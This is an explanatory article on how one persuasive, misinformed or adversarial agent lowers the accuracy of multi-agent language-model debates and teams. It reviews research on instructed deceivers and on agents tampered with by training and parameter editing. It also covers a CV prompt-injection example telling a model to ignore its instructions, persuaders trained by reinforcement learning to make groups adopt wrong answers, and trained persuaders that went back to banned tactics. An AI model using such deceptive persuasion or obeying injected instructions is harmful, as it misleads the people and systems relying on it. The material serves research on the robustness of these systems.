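# How one persuasive or adversarial agent steers a group of language models

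## What it means for one agent to steer a group

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers increasingly run several of these models as a group, whose members exchange messages before the group answers a question or acts. Developers hope the members will divide the work and catch one another's mistakes, but a member's messages can also mislead the others. One member steers the group when its messages or vote lead the group to an answer or action it would not have reached with an ordinary member in its place.

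A member of the group is usually called an agent, which is a language model with a role, a memory of the conversation and sometimes tools, such as web search. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as a loop in which software processes the model's output, for instance by running code the model has selected, and adds the result to the model's next input. Messages from other agents are added in the same way, so one agent can affect another's answer only through text in that input.

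The persuader is the agent that pushes the group towards a wrong answer, and that answer is its target answer. An honest agent is one that tries to do the group's task. It may still be wrong, and if other agents adopt its mistake, it is a persuader too.

### How a debate runs

Much of the research uses a procedure called multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate with a puzzle. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems is that? (There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so 595.)

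In round one, two copies of the same model answer without seeing each other's work. One gets 595. The other makes mistakes in its algebra, resorts to trial and error and gets 225. In round two, each copy receives the other's full solution and a request for an updated answer. The first copy keeps 595. The second now uses the correct figure of 140 rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In round three, the second copy reads the first's solution again and switches to 595.

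Du and colleagues relied on the agents converging like this. Later experiments usually end with an explicit majority vote. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, for example, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) take the most common answer after the last round. They chose three agents and three rounds. With two agents, one hostile member prevents any majority, and with two rounds the agents can respond to each other only once.

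The procedure worked well in the original tests. On grade-school maths problems, one agent scored 77%, three agents voting without discussion scored 81%, and three agents debating scored 85%. But Du and colleagues noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that a group sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### Who reads whom

In that debate, every agent reads every other agent's messages. Other groups have a different communication graph, which is the map of which agents can read whose messages. In a chain, messages travel one way. For example, an analyst sends a plan to a coder, who sends a program to a tester. A persuader near the start of a chain doesn't need to win over a majority, because the later agents build on whatever it passes to them.

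Many working systems have a leader. *InconLens* (2026) describes a central orchestrator that breaks a request into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents, tracks their progress and decides when to stop. A worker in such a team advises the leader and has no vote, but it can steer the whole group by convincing the leader alone.

Agents can also communicate through shared memory. *DiLLS* (2026) gives the example of MetaGPT, where agents draw on a common pool of messages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) gives blackboards and shared documents as other examples, and lists missing access controls among the problems of naive designs. A false entry in shared memory can reach agents that took no part in the exchange it came from.

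How much the shape of the group matters is unsettled. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into teams built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams (where all agents talk to each other) and 23.7% in chains. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports a nearly opposite result for hierarchies. Under faulty messages, flat teams kept a 53.0% success rate, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams and 3.3% for chains. Both results could be right if resilience depends on information having a second route. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent saw several versions of the answer, whereas the hierarchies that failed had only one path for the evidence they needed.

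### Four kinds of persuader

The simplest persuader is an honest agent that states a mistake with confidence. It reads what the other agents read, and they can argue it out of its error. Groups of honest agents do themselves a good deal of damage this way. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B on hard competition maths. At the first chance to revise, the agents changed their answers only 12.3% of the time, but 89.1% of those changes ended in a wrong answer.

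An instructed persuader is an agent told to deceive the group. Amayuelas and colleagues give it a wrong answer, tell it to convince the others, and remind it after every round to hold its position. Nilayam and colleagues use a script to change the correct answer into a plausible wrong one, then prompt the model to commit to that answer and argue for it briefly, without checking or hedging. The model can reason privately before it writes the message that the others read. It sees their previous answers and can rebut them, but it has the same length limit and no control over their prompts or the vote count.

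An attacker can also tamper with a model before it is deployed. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, assume an attacker with full access to one agent but no control over any prompt. The attacker first uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of replies, to make it favour the reply that offers more evidence. The attacker then edits the model's internal parameters to change a particular fact. The altered agent states the falsehood as it would any other fact and makes up support for it. Its prompt is ordinary, so inspecting its instructions would not reveal the tampering.

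Finally, an attacker can take over a sound agent through something it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. This attacker only needs to control a document or web page that the agent reads, and may never see the group's conversation. The hijacked agent still has its memory and tools, and the other agents still read its messages.

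Distributed systems engineers call all of these Byzantine agents, meaning agents that may behave arbitrarily through fault or malice. The differences matter for persuasion because only the sincerely mistaken agent is likely to change its position in response to a good counterargument.

### The vote and the talk

A persuader can change a result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

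$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Suppose an agent that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of the three. The group now succeeds only if both of the other agents are right, which happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64. (If only one is right, the group has either a wrong majority or a three-way split, which counts as a failure here.) The replacement lowers the group's accuracy by almost 26 percentage points.

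Now suppose the persuader talks, and each honest agent that began with the right answer abandons it 20% of the time. Each honest agent then finishes right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both finish right with probability 0.64², or about 41%, a further drop of 23 percentage points.

Adding agents to a group weakens the effect of one agent's vote much more than the effect of its persuasion. With five agents, the same calculation gives a correct majority 94% of the time if all are honest and 82% if one always votes for a wrong answer. The figure falls to 55% if that agent also talks each correct agent out of its answer a fifth of the time.

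All of this assumes statistical independence, both in the agents' first answers and in whether they give way. Papers often say that agents answer "independently", but Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, state that they mean only that agents answer without communicating. The classic argument for majority voting, the Condorcet jury theorem, also relies on statistical independence. Under the theorem, a larger jury is more reliable if each voter is more often right than wrong and voters err independently. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that this guarantee no longer holds when errors are correlated.

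Language models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. This overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones.

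The effect on the 64% figure is easy to work out. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together, given their error rates and the correlation ρ between their errors. For two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time, it implies

$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.64 + 0.16\rho$$

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' text answers, which would raise the group's accuracy from 64% to 68%. With perfect correlation, the group scores 80%, the same as three honest agents, so the wrong vote has no effect. Under independence, it lowered accuracy by 26 points. Perfect correlation removes 16 of those points because the two remaining honest agents are right together more often, and the other 10 because three honest agents who always err together gain nothing from voting.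 Persuasion can be correlated too. If an argument works on both honest agents or on neither, as it might with two copies of one model, the group's accuracy is 51% rather than 41%.

Researchers disagree about whether discussion helps an honest group. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine debate variants 73.8%. To explain this, they model each agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. In every round, the agent counts how many members, including itself, gave each answer and adds that count to the answer's weight. If the agents start with the same weights, the expected share of weight on the correct answer doesn't change, so discussion neither helps nor hurts on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive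 Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion beats voting under other conditions.

In Choi and colleagues' model, a persuader that never changes its answer draws honest agents toward that answer. Suppose a group has two honest agents and one persuader fixed on a wrong answer, and each honest agent starts with weights that add up to ten, with eight on the correct answer. After one round, an honest agent has added three to its total but on average only 1.6 to the correct answer, so the correct share drops from 80% to about 74%. It keeps dropping with each round. The model counts answers and ignores arguments, so repetition alone causes the drop.

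### Measuring the damage

Four measures recur in the literature. Accuracy change, from Amayuelas and colleagues, compares the majority's accuracy in the last round with that in the first:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{first}}$$

In the three-agent example this is 41 − 64, or −23 points. The starting figure already includes the persuader's vote, so the difference leaves out the accuracy lost to that vote. Compared with an all-honest group (89.6%), the full loss is 49 points. Opposite changes also cancel out. Hao and colleagues compared giving agents their peers' reasoning with only asking them to reconsider. Seeing the reasoning made the majority right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, so the net change was zero.

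Adversary agreement is the share of the other agents' answers that match the persuader's. For N questions and M agents,

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{\text{number of other agents' answers that match the persuader's}}{N(M-1)}$$

Some agents will agree with the persuader through their own mistakes, so the rise in agreement from the first round to the last is more informative. In the example, agreement would rise from 20% to 36% if every wrong agent happened to choose the target answer. This measure doesn't count agents that the persuader merely confuses into choosing a different wrong answer.

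Nilayam and colleagues define the other two. The harmful-revision rate looks only at answers that honest agents change:

$$\text{harmful-revision rate} = \frac{\text{changes that end in a wrong answer}}{\text{all changes}}$$

The share of changes that are harmful doesn't measure how often agents change. In the example it is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the persuader succeeded one time in fifty. It also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as harm, although the group is no worse off. And when the share is already high, an adversary can't raise it much. Among the Llama agents on hard maths, 89.1% of changes were harmful with no adversary present, and 87.2% were harmful when one agent was made hostile.

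The flip rate caught what that figure hid. Let C₀ be the number of questions that all honest agents answer correctly at the start, and C_F the number of those that they all still answer correctly at the end:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{C_0 - C_F}{C_0}$$

For the same Llama groups, the flip rate rose from 13.6% to 30.8%. In the worked example, where the persuader has a 20% chance of persuading each of two honest agents, the flip rate is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, because persuading either one counts as a flip. The group's vote can still be correct after a flip. The flip rate also excludes every question on which some honest agent started wrong, so it misses cases where the persuader kept an agent from correcting itself. Flip rates for groups with two and three honest agents aren't strictly comparable, because a third agent makes it harder for all of them to start out correct and adds one more who could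 be persuaded.

Nilayam and colleagues exclude the persuader's own answers, which are wrong by design, from both rates. Including them would lower average accuracy across the three members of the example group from 80% to 53% as soon as the persuader joined, even if it influenced nobody. Someone who has to act on the group's vote will still want to know how accurate the majority is with the persuader's vote counted.

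Even when a study counts only honest agents, the persuader may not have caused every change of answer. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider questions on which their group had disagreed. In a control run, the agents saw no other agent's answer, and 37% of the answers still changed. When the agents did see their peers' answers, 47% changed, and more than half of those changes came from agents that had also switched in the control run. A raw count of changed answers therefore overstates persuasion unless it is compared with a run in which nobody tries to persuade.

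## How one adversarial debater lowers a group's accuracy

In 2024 Amayuelas and colleagues tested how much one agent instructed to persuade the others could lower a group's accuracy in a debate with three agents and three rounds. They drew 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets: MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (Supreme Court cases). They ran the debates five times, with all three agents on the same model. The table gives the percentage of questions the majority answered correctly in the first and last rounds.

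| Question set | GPT-3.5, first → last | GPT-4o, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 → 26.0 | 81.0 → 75.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.2 → 21.6 | 57.4 → 60.0 |
| MedMCQA | 43.2 → 23.2 | 70.5 → 64.9 |
| Scalr | 43.6 → 21.4 | 58.1 → 66.9 |

The GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. On MMLU, their honest agents' accuracy fell by 28 points, while their agreement with the adversary rose by about the same amount, from 33% to 60%. This suggests that most agents that gave up a correct answer switched to the adversary's answer. Groups of three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters lost 9 to 25 points.

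GPT-4o groups changed little, and agreement with the adversary fell on all four datasets. Some of that resilience may reflect weak persuasion, because the persuader was also GPT-4o and didn't always follow its instructions. On MMLU, it gave the correct answer to 33% of questions in the first round and 16% in the last. The honest agents' accuracy on that dataset fell only from 85.0% to 83.5%, so most of the six-point fall in the group vote's accuracy came from the persuader's own answers getting worse.

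These changes also leave out the effect of the persuader's first-round vote. On TruthfulQA, the honest GPT-4o agents began with 66.6% of answers right, but the majority vote scored 57.4%. Amayuelas and colleagues report that accuracy was 10% to almost 40% lower than in debates with no persuader, and that every model did worse, including GPT-4o.

The models in that experiment are old, but *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a persuader with no special training still cut the accuracy of honest Qwen3.5-9B agents from 69% to 61%. Each group had three honest agents, one of which was instructed to be suggestible.

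### More rounds and more agents

When Amayuelas and colleagues ran TruthfulQA debates for up to nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even with the extra time. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell from round to round in about the same proportion as in smaller groups. This fits the earlier calculation, in which adding agents offset the persuader's vote much better than its persuasion.

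In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that a single persuader lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help.

### Replacing one agent with an outsider

Both experiments measure the harm a persuader does. Nilayam and colleagues also measure what the group loses by not having a good agent in the persuader's place. They started with uniform groups, in which three copies of one model debate for five rounds. They then formed mixed groups by replacing one copy with an outsider, an agent built on a different model. The outsider was either honest or instructed to defend a wrong answer.

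The main test used Llama-3.1-70B agents, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the outsider, on 262 hard competition problems, and ran every debate three times. At the first opportunity to revise, the harmful-revision rate was 89% in the uniform group, 35% with an honest outsider and 90% with an adversarial one.

On that measure, the uniform group did as badly as the group with an adversarial outsider. But the Llama agents revised their answers far more often when an outsider was present, presumably because copies of one model have less to disagree about. Out of every hundred answers, the uniform group made about one correction and 11 harmful changes. With an honest outsider there were 27 corrections and 15 harmful changes, and with an adversarial one there were 4 corrections and 40 harmful changes. The Llama agents started at about 44% accuracy in all three groups. After five rounds, their accuracy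 was 42% in the uniform group, 71% with the honest outsider and 22% with the adversarial one.

Nilayam and colleagues define the honest bonus B as how far an honest outsider lowers the harmful-revision rate, here 53.9 points, and the adversarial penalty P as how far an adversarial outsider raises it, here 0.9 points. The sum of the two, 54.8 points, is the replacement cost, which is how much the rate rises when someone compromises a previously honest outsider. Nearly all of that rise comes from losing the outsider's help.

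Now suppose the person building the group doesn't know whether an outsider is honest and gives it a probability q of being adversarial. Adding it lowers the expected harmful-revision rate as long as (1 − q)B is larger than qP. The two are equal at the break-even probability

$$q^* = \frac{B}{B+P}$$

For the Llama groups this comes to 98%. Taken literally, one should add an outsider even when it is almost certainly hostile.

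That can't be good advice for a group whose accuracy the hostile outsider halves. The harmful-revision rate starts at 89%, so the penalty could never exceed 11 points. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the break-even only for harmful revisions, but the same formula works for the honest agents' final accuracy and gives quite different answers.

| Honest agents and task | Measure | Uniform group | Honest outsider | Adversarial outsider | Break-even |
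|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | Harmful revisions | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 98% |
| | Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | Harmful revisions | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% | 88% |
| | Final accuracy | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school maths | Harmful revisions | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% | 76% |
| | Final accuracy | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

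For the smallest models, including an outsider lowers expected accuracy once the chance that it is hostile passes about one in three. For GPT-4.1, including one is worthwhile at almost any chance of hostility, because the adversarial outsider hardly affected accuracy. Even these thresholds overstate the acceptable risk, because they ignore the outsider's own vote. They also treat a lost correction and a new error as equally bad, as Nilayam and colleagues point out about their own thresholds. Someone who minds new errors more should accept an outsider only when the chance of hostility is lower.

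The honest outsider, gpt-oss-120b, is a newer reasoning model than Llama-3.1-70B, so it may have helped because it was better at maths rather than because it was different. None of the groups separates the two explanations.

### Adding an honest outsider to a compromised group

Nilayam and colleagues then changed the makeup of groups that already contained a persuader. In one such group of three Llama agents, the flip rate had risen to 31% when one agent was hostile. When the team kept the hostile agent and replaced one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the flip rate fell to 6%.

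Some of that fall is automatic, because the flip rate counts every honest agent, including the outsider. Replacing an easily persuaded agent with one that is harder to persuade lowers the rate even if the other agent is as persuadable as before. As a rough bound, if at least one of two Llama agents goes wrong on 31% of questions, each goes wrong on at least 15% of them on average. Pairing one such agent with an outsider that is never persuaded would still leave a flip rate of about 15%. The remaining Llama agent therefore seems to have become harder to persuade too, although the two flip rates cover somewhat different questions.

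The defence also worked for GPT-4.1, but the effects were smaller. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, a hostile copy of GPT-4.1 raised the flip rate from 0.4% to 7.3%, and an honest outsider lowered it to 2.6%. On hard maths, the hostile copy made almost no difference (9.1% against 8.7%), and the outsider lowered the rate to 5.4%.

In the GPT-4.1 maths debates, honest agents finished with 1,173 correct answers both with and without the persuader, but not on the same questions. In 78 cases an agent ended up right only in the honest group, and in another 78 only in the group with the persuader. Sometimes the persuader kept the debate on a wrong answer and stopped an agent from correcting itself. At other times its presence seems to have kept agents from abandoning a right answer.

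Nilayam and colleagues also varied the hostile message on 100 of these problems, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate fake derivation. The flip rate stayed between 5% and 10%, with no trend. They conclude that the effect comes from having a member committed to a wrong answer, whatever its argument. The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because the persuader barely raised GPT-4.1's flip rate on hard maths and the models could easily check its errors.

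Debate somewhat harmed the uniform Llama groups even without an adversary, but much less than their harmful-revision rate of 89% suggests. At the first revision, about 1% of answers changed from wrong to right and accuracy fell by about 2 points, so only about 3–4% of answers can have changed from right to wrong. Since 11% of answers changed in a way that counted as harmful, roughly two-thirds of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

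### Misinformed members and the decision rule

An agent can also mislead a group because it has read something false. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to zero, one, two or all three agents in a group, without instructing any of them to deceive. They tested three open-weight models on everyday reasoning, factual questions and moral judgements. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points.

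In June 2026 Becker and colleagues reported that debate reduced this damage compared with asking a single agent. Their revised paper adds a tougher comparison, a majority vote among three copies that answer separately, with as many of them having read the false passage as in the debate. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this vote, and on moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. The apparent protection came from the two agents that hadn't read the passage outvoting the one that had, and debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them.

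Debate helped when most of the agents were misinformed. Voting after a debate was up to 24 points more accurate than voting separately, though Llama-3.3 benefited on only some tasks. Even so, when all three agents had read the misleading passage, their debate scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it. These are close to worst cases, because the debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer.

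Becker and colleagues also looked at how the error spreads. When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed agent, it adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than it adopted the answer of a dissenting uninformed agent. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers in 50–93% of pairs, against 7–39% for uninformed agents, so it had more chances to win someone over. The uninformed agents also rarely persuaded it to change its answer. In groups of five, only 10–36% of misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

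The group's accuracy also depends on how it decides. Becker and colleagues compared an anonymous vote with a form of consensus in which the last speaker's final answer becomes the group's. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points better in four of the nine combinations of model and task, mainly because consensus sometimes let the misinformed agent decide. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus did as well or better. A vote is therefore the better choice for a designer who expects at most one bad member. The better method may also depend on model size. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in honest debates about legal questions, voting suited models of about 8 billion parameters, while consensus generally suited those above 30 billion.

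### An adviser who misleads a leader

A team whose leader makes the decision has no vote to protect it from a misleading member. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) had a leader agent calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from an adviser. The calculation needs a friction factor, which for slow, smooth flow is 64 divided by the Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is). The adviser insisted on 25 rather than 64, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32.

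The leader and its adviser both ran on GPT-4o mini. When its instructions warned about misleading advice, the leader rejected the adviser's wrong answer 47% of the time. Without the warning, it accepted the wrong answer in every trial. Removing an instruction to be concise raised the rejection rate to as much as 87%, perhaps because a leader that writes at length is more likely to solve the problem itself first.

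The warning sometimes led leaders with only honest advisers to keep looking for a deceiver until they ran out of turns without deciding. Becker and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning about a document rather than another agent, telling debaters that their extra information might be unreliable. This warning recovered up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read a false passage, and it did no measurable harm when the passage was true.

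Speaking order made a large difference in Wiesmeier and colleagues' study. The leader never accepted the wrong answer when an honest adviser spoke before the misleading one, but accepted it 30% of the time when the misleading adviser spoke first. Becker and colleagues found the reverse in debates. Uninformed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and 0–17% when it spoke first. The two results may be compatible. If later speakers in a debate read the false answer before giving their own, those who still disagree have already resisted it once and are probably harder to persuade afterwards.

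The leader was good at spotting crude errors but worse at spotting subtle ones. On a beam-bending problem, it accepted a formula for the wrong cross-section shape less than 10% of the time, but was much more likely to accept the right kind of formula applied to the wrong axis. In a division problem, it mistook a slightly wrong result for a rounding difference half the time.

Leaders built on GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted the adviser's friction factor, but with about 30 trials for each, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 12%. Wiesmeier and colleagues count any final answer other than the adviser's as a rejection, so a leader can reject the bad advice and still be wrong. GPT-4o reached the correct pressure loss only 62% of the time.

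### One deceiver in a layered mixture

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a request, a second layer reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final model combines them. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a version with three agents in each of the first two layers and one at the end. The final model alone decides the answer, like a team's leader, but it can't question the other agents.

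The worst result came from a reading test on long stories. The final model, Mixtral-8x22B, couldn't see the story and had to rely on the second layer's arguments. The other agents each had part of the text, and the honest ones also knew the correct answer. Mixtral got 37.9% of questions right by itself and 92.8% with six honest agents. When Wolf and colleagues made one agent in the second layer argue for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%, even though the other two agents in that layer still argued for the right answer.

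This test was unusually favourable to the deceiver because the final model could not check what it read. In AlpacaEval, by contrast, where a judge model compares replies to general requests with those of GPT-4, the final model saw the full request and could have answered it on its own. One deceiver still lowered the win rate of a mixture led by Llama-3.1-70B from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain from using a mixture.

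The damage deceivers did again depended on their position, but also on whether they read honest answers. In reading tests where the agents had the whole story, Wolf and colleagues placed three deceivers in either the first or the second layer. Those in the second layer were closer to the final decision but did less damage, because reading honest answers made their own arguments less deceptive. When the experimenters made them ignore those answers, deceivers did more damage in the second layer than in the first.

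## How a persuader can be made stronger

In most of the experiments described so far, the persuader was an ordinary model instructed to deceive, and it sent the first argument it wrote. An attacker could instead have the model write several arguments and send the best one, or train it on arguments that had worked before. Results from instructed persuaders therefore understate the risk. In Ju, Sun and colleagues' *Persuasion from Within*, an instructed persuader cut honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 61%. Accuracy fell to 25% once the persuader had trained on the group's behaviour and could choose among drafts.

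### Choosing drafts and adding information

The easiest way to strengthen a persuader is to have it choose the best of several arguments, which requires no training. In a follow-up to their main experiment, Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary write several arguments for its wrong answer at every turn. A second model ranked them by how well each compared with a dummy argument for the correct answer, and the adversary sent the top-ranked one. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 groups then lost 32 points of accuracy over the debate, up from 26. GPT-4o groups lost 5 points, whereas they had gained 3 in the main experiment.

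However, agreement with the GPT-3.5 adversary rose by 30 points when it sent the selected arguments, compared with 40 when it sent its first draft. The extra damage may have come from agents that settled on other wrong answers, or from chance, since the test used only 100 questions.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried retrieval, giving the adversary text from web pages related to each question. With retrieval, agreement with the GPT-4o adversary rose by 2.5 points instead of falling by 10, but the group's accuracy hardly changed. The GPT-3.5 adversary did slightly worse than before, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra text. The pages may also have been little help in arguing for a wrong answer, because sources collected for TruthfulQA questions tend to support the true one.

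Ju, Sun and colleagues later tested two versions of draft selection, including this one, on newer models. With ten drafts to choose from, the persuader brought honest agents down to 58% in one version and 56% in the other, compared with 61% for a single draft.

### Training on arguments that worked

A persuader can also learn from its own successes and failures. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models try to make a single listener accept a false fact, such as the wrong city for a writer's career. The untrained persuaders tended to repeat themselves, and even the best struggled to succeed more than half the time. The researchers then had each persuader argue for the same falsehood using different psychological strategies, and paired messages the listener accepted with messages it rejected. Preference training on these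 pairs, drawn from 3,000 facts, made the persuaders more successful without noticeably harming their general abilities. When Ju, Sun and colleagues reproduced the method in a group debate, it lowered honest agents' accuracy to 54%.

Preference training of this kind uses a fixed collection of messages. In reinforcement learning, the persuader keeps writing new messages, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that changed the listener's answer. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader called P-RL this way in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, using 717 TruthfulQA questions and roughly 52,000 practice conversations. On 50 TruthfulQA questions held back from training, P-RL lowered accuracy from 66% to 30%. In Ju, Sun and colleagues' debates, it lowered accuracy to 43%, more than any other earlier method, although it had only 3 billion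 parameters and had trained on different questions.

Rewarding a persuader for changing the listener's mind does not favor honest arguments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes attempts to correct this by telling persuaders which tactics were prohibited or by first training them on examples without those tactics. Both worked at first, but the persuaders soon returned to the prohibited tactics as reinforcement learning continued. Those that had been told the rules broke them even though their written reasoning referred to the rules. A developer who trains an agent to be persuasive for a legitimate purpose could therefore end up with a deceptive one.

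### Modelling what the listener believes

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, tried to make a small model adapt to its listener, as human persuaders do. Before each message, their persuader lists three likely objections to its claim, and a separate classifier estimates how far the listener agrees with each one. The persuader trains by reinforcement learning with these estimates in its input.

The reward depends on how much room the listener had left to move. If S is the listener's agreement with the claim before the message, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S′ is its agreement after replying, a successful message earns

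$$r = \frac{S' - S}{1 - S}$$

Moving a listener's agreement from 0.8 to 0.9 earns the persuader 0.5, while moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 earns 0.125. The persuader therefore gains more from the same shift when the listener already mostly agrees.

Han and colleagues tested this on contested opinions, with one listener and three turns each. Against the listener used in training, the untrained 3-billion-parameter persuader raised agreement by 8.4 points on average, ordinary reinforcement learning by 14.7 and ToMAP by 19.2. ToMAP needed the estimates of the listener's attitudes to beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A version trained with only the list of objections raised agreement by 11.9 points. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual attitudes raised the result only to 19.4, so the classifier's estimates were nearly as useful as the actual attitudes. An untrained persuader given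 the same information did not improve (8.2 points).

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) includes the listener's beliefs in the persuader's reward. Training probes these beliefs during the conversation, so the persuader gets credit for progress before the final outcome. This worked substantially better than rewarding the outcome alone, including with listeners the persuader had never encountered. The persuader also learned to find out what the listener believed before trying to change it.

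Skill at changing one listener's opinion doesn't necessarily carry over to a group answering factual questions. In Ju, Sun and colleagues' debates, the published ToMAP model left honest agents at 60%, almost the same as with an untrained persuader.

### An insider trained on its own group

Ju, Sun and colleagues built a persuader, which they call an insider, to influence a group. In the main test, it joins three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B to debate 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, each for three rounds. The insider defends a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout each debate. The researchers ran every debate three times and scored only the honest agents' final answers, so the insider can do harm only by changing those answers.

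The insider can't look inside the honest agents, but it knows their instructions and has transcripts of earlier debates. It uses these to train a world model, a smaller language model that imitates the honest agents and writes the message and answer each would give next. After the first round, the world model predicted the next answer correctly 83% of the time. That is close to the best possible result because the agents' replies are partly random. A second reply from the real agents matched the first only 85% of the time.

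The insider then improves in four steps. It first writes several candidate messages for situations in old transcripts. The world model ranks these by how strongly they would push the honest agents towards the target answer, and preference training teaches the insider to favour the higher-ranked ones. The insider then trains by reinforcement learning in 6,400 debates against the world model. It receives a reward of +1 if the simulated majority chooses the target answer, −1 if it chooses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, with smaller rewards along the way for making the target answer more likely. After that, the insider debates the real agents about 3,000 times and goes through a second round of preference training on the drafts from those debates.

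The last step happens during the debate itself. At each turn the insider writes eight drafts and scores each draft m by the average probability, according to the world model, that an honest agent will give the target answer next:

$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i(\text{target answer} \mid m)$$

It sends the draft with the highest score. The table shows how accurate the honest agents were after each step.

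| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained | 61.0% |
| After first preference training | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.4% |
| After second preference training | 31.9% |
| Also choosing among eight drafts | 25.4% |

Most of the persuader's added strength came from training. Accuracy recovered by 6.5 points when the experimenters removed the choice of drafts, and by 30 points, to 55.2%, when they removed the training but kept the choice.

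These results count against Nilayam and colleagues' conclusion that commitment to a wrong answer does the harm, whatever the argument. The insider always gave the target answer, so its commitment never varied, yet better arguments more than quadrupled the damage. The world model's accuracy also suggests that the content of the arguments matters. On turns when an honest agent changed its answer, the world model predicted the new answer 66% of the time, compared with 46% for a simpler model given the agents' votes but not what they had written.

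The insider's lead over P-RL on MMLU-Pro, 25% against 43%, is partly due to the insider having trained on that benchmark when P-RL had not. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions that neither persuader had trained on, accuracy fell from 84% to 45% with P-RL and 34% with the insider. On the 50 held-back TruthfulQA questions, the two were about equally effective when both could choose among eight drafts. The insider still had an advantage in both of these comparisons, because only it had practised on the same honest agents.

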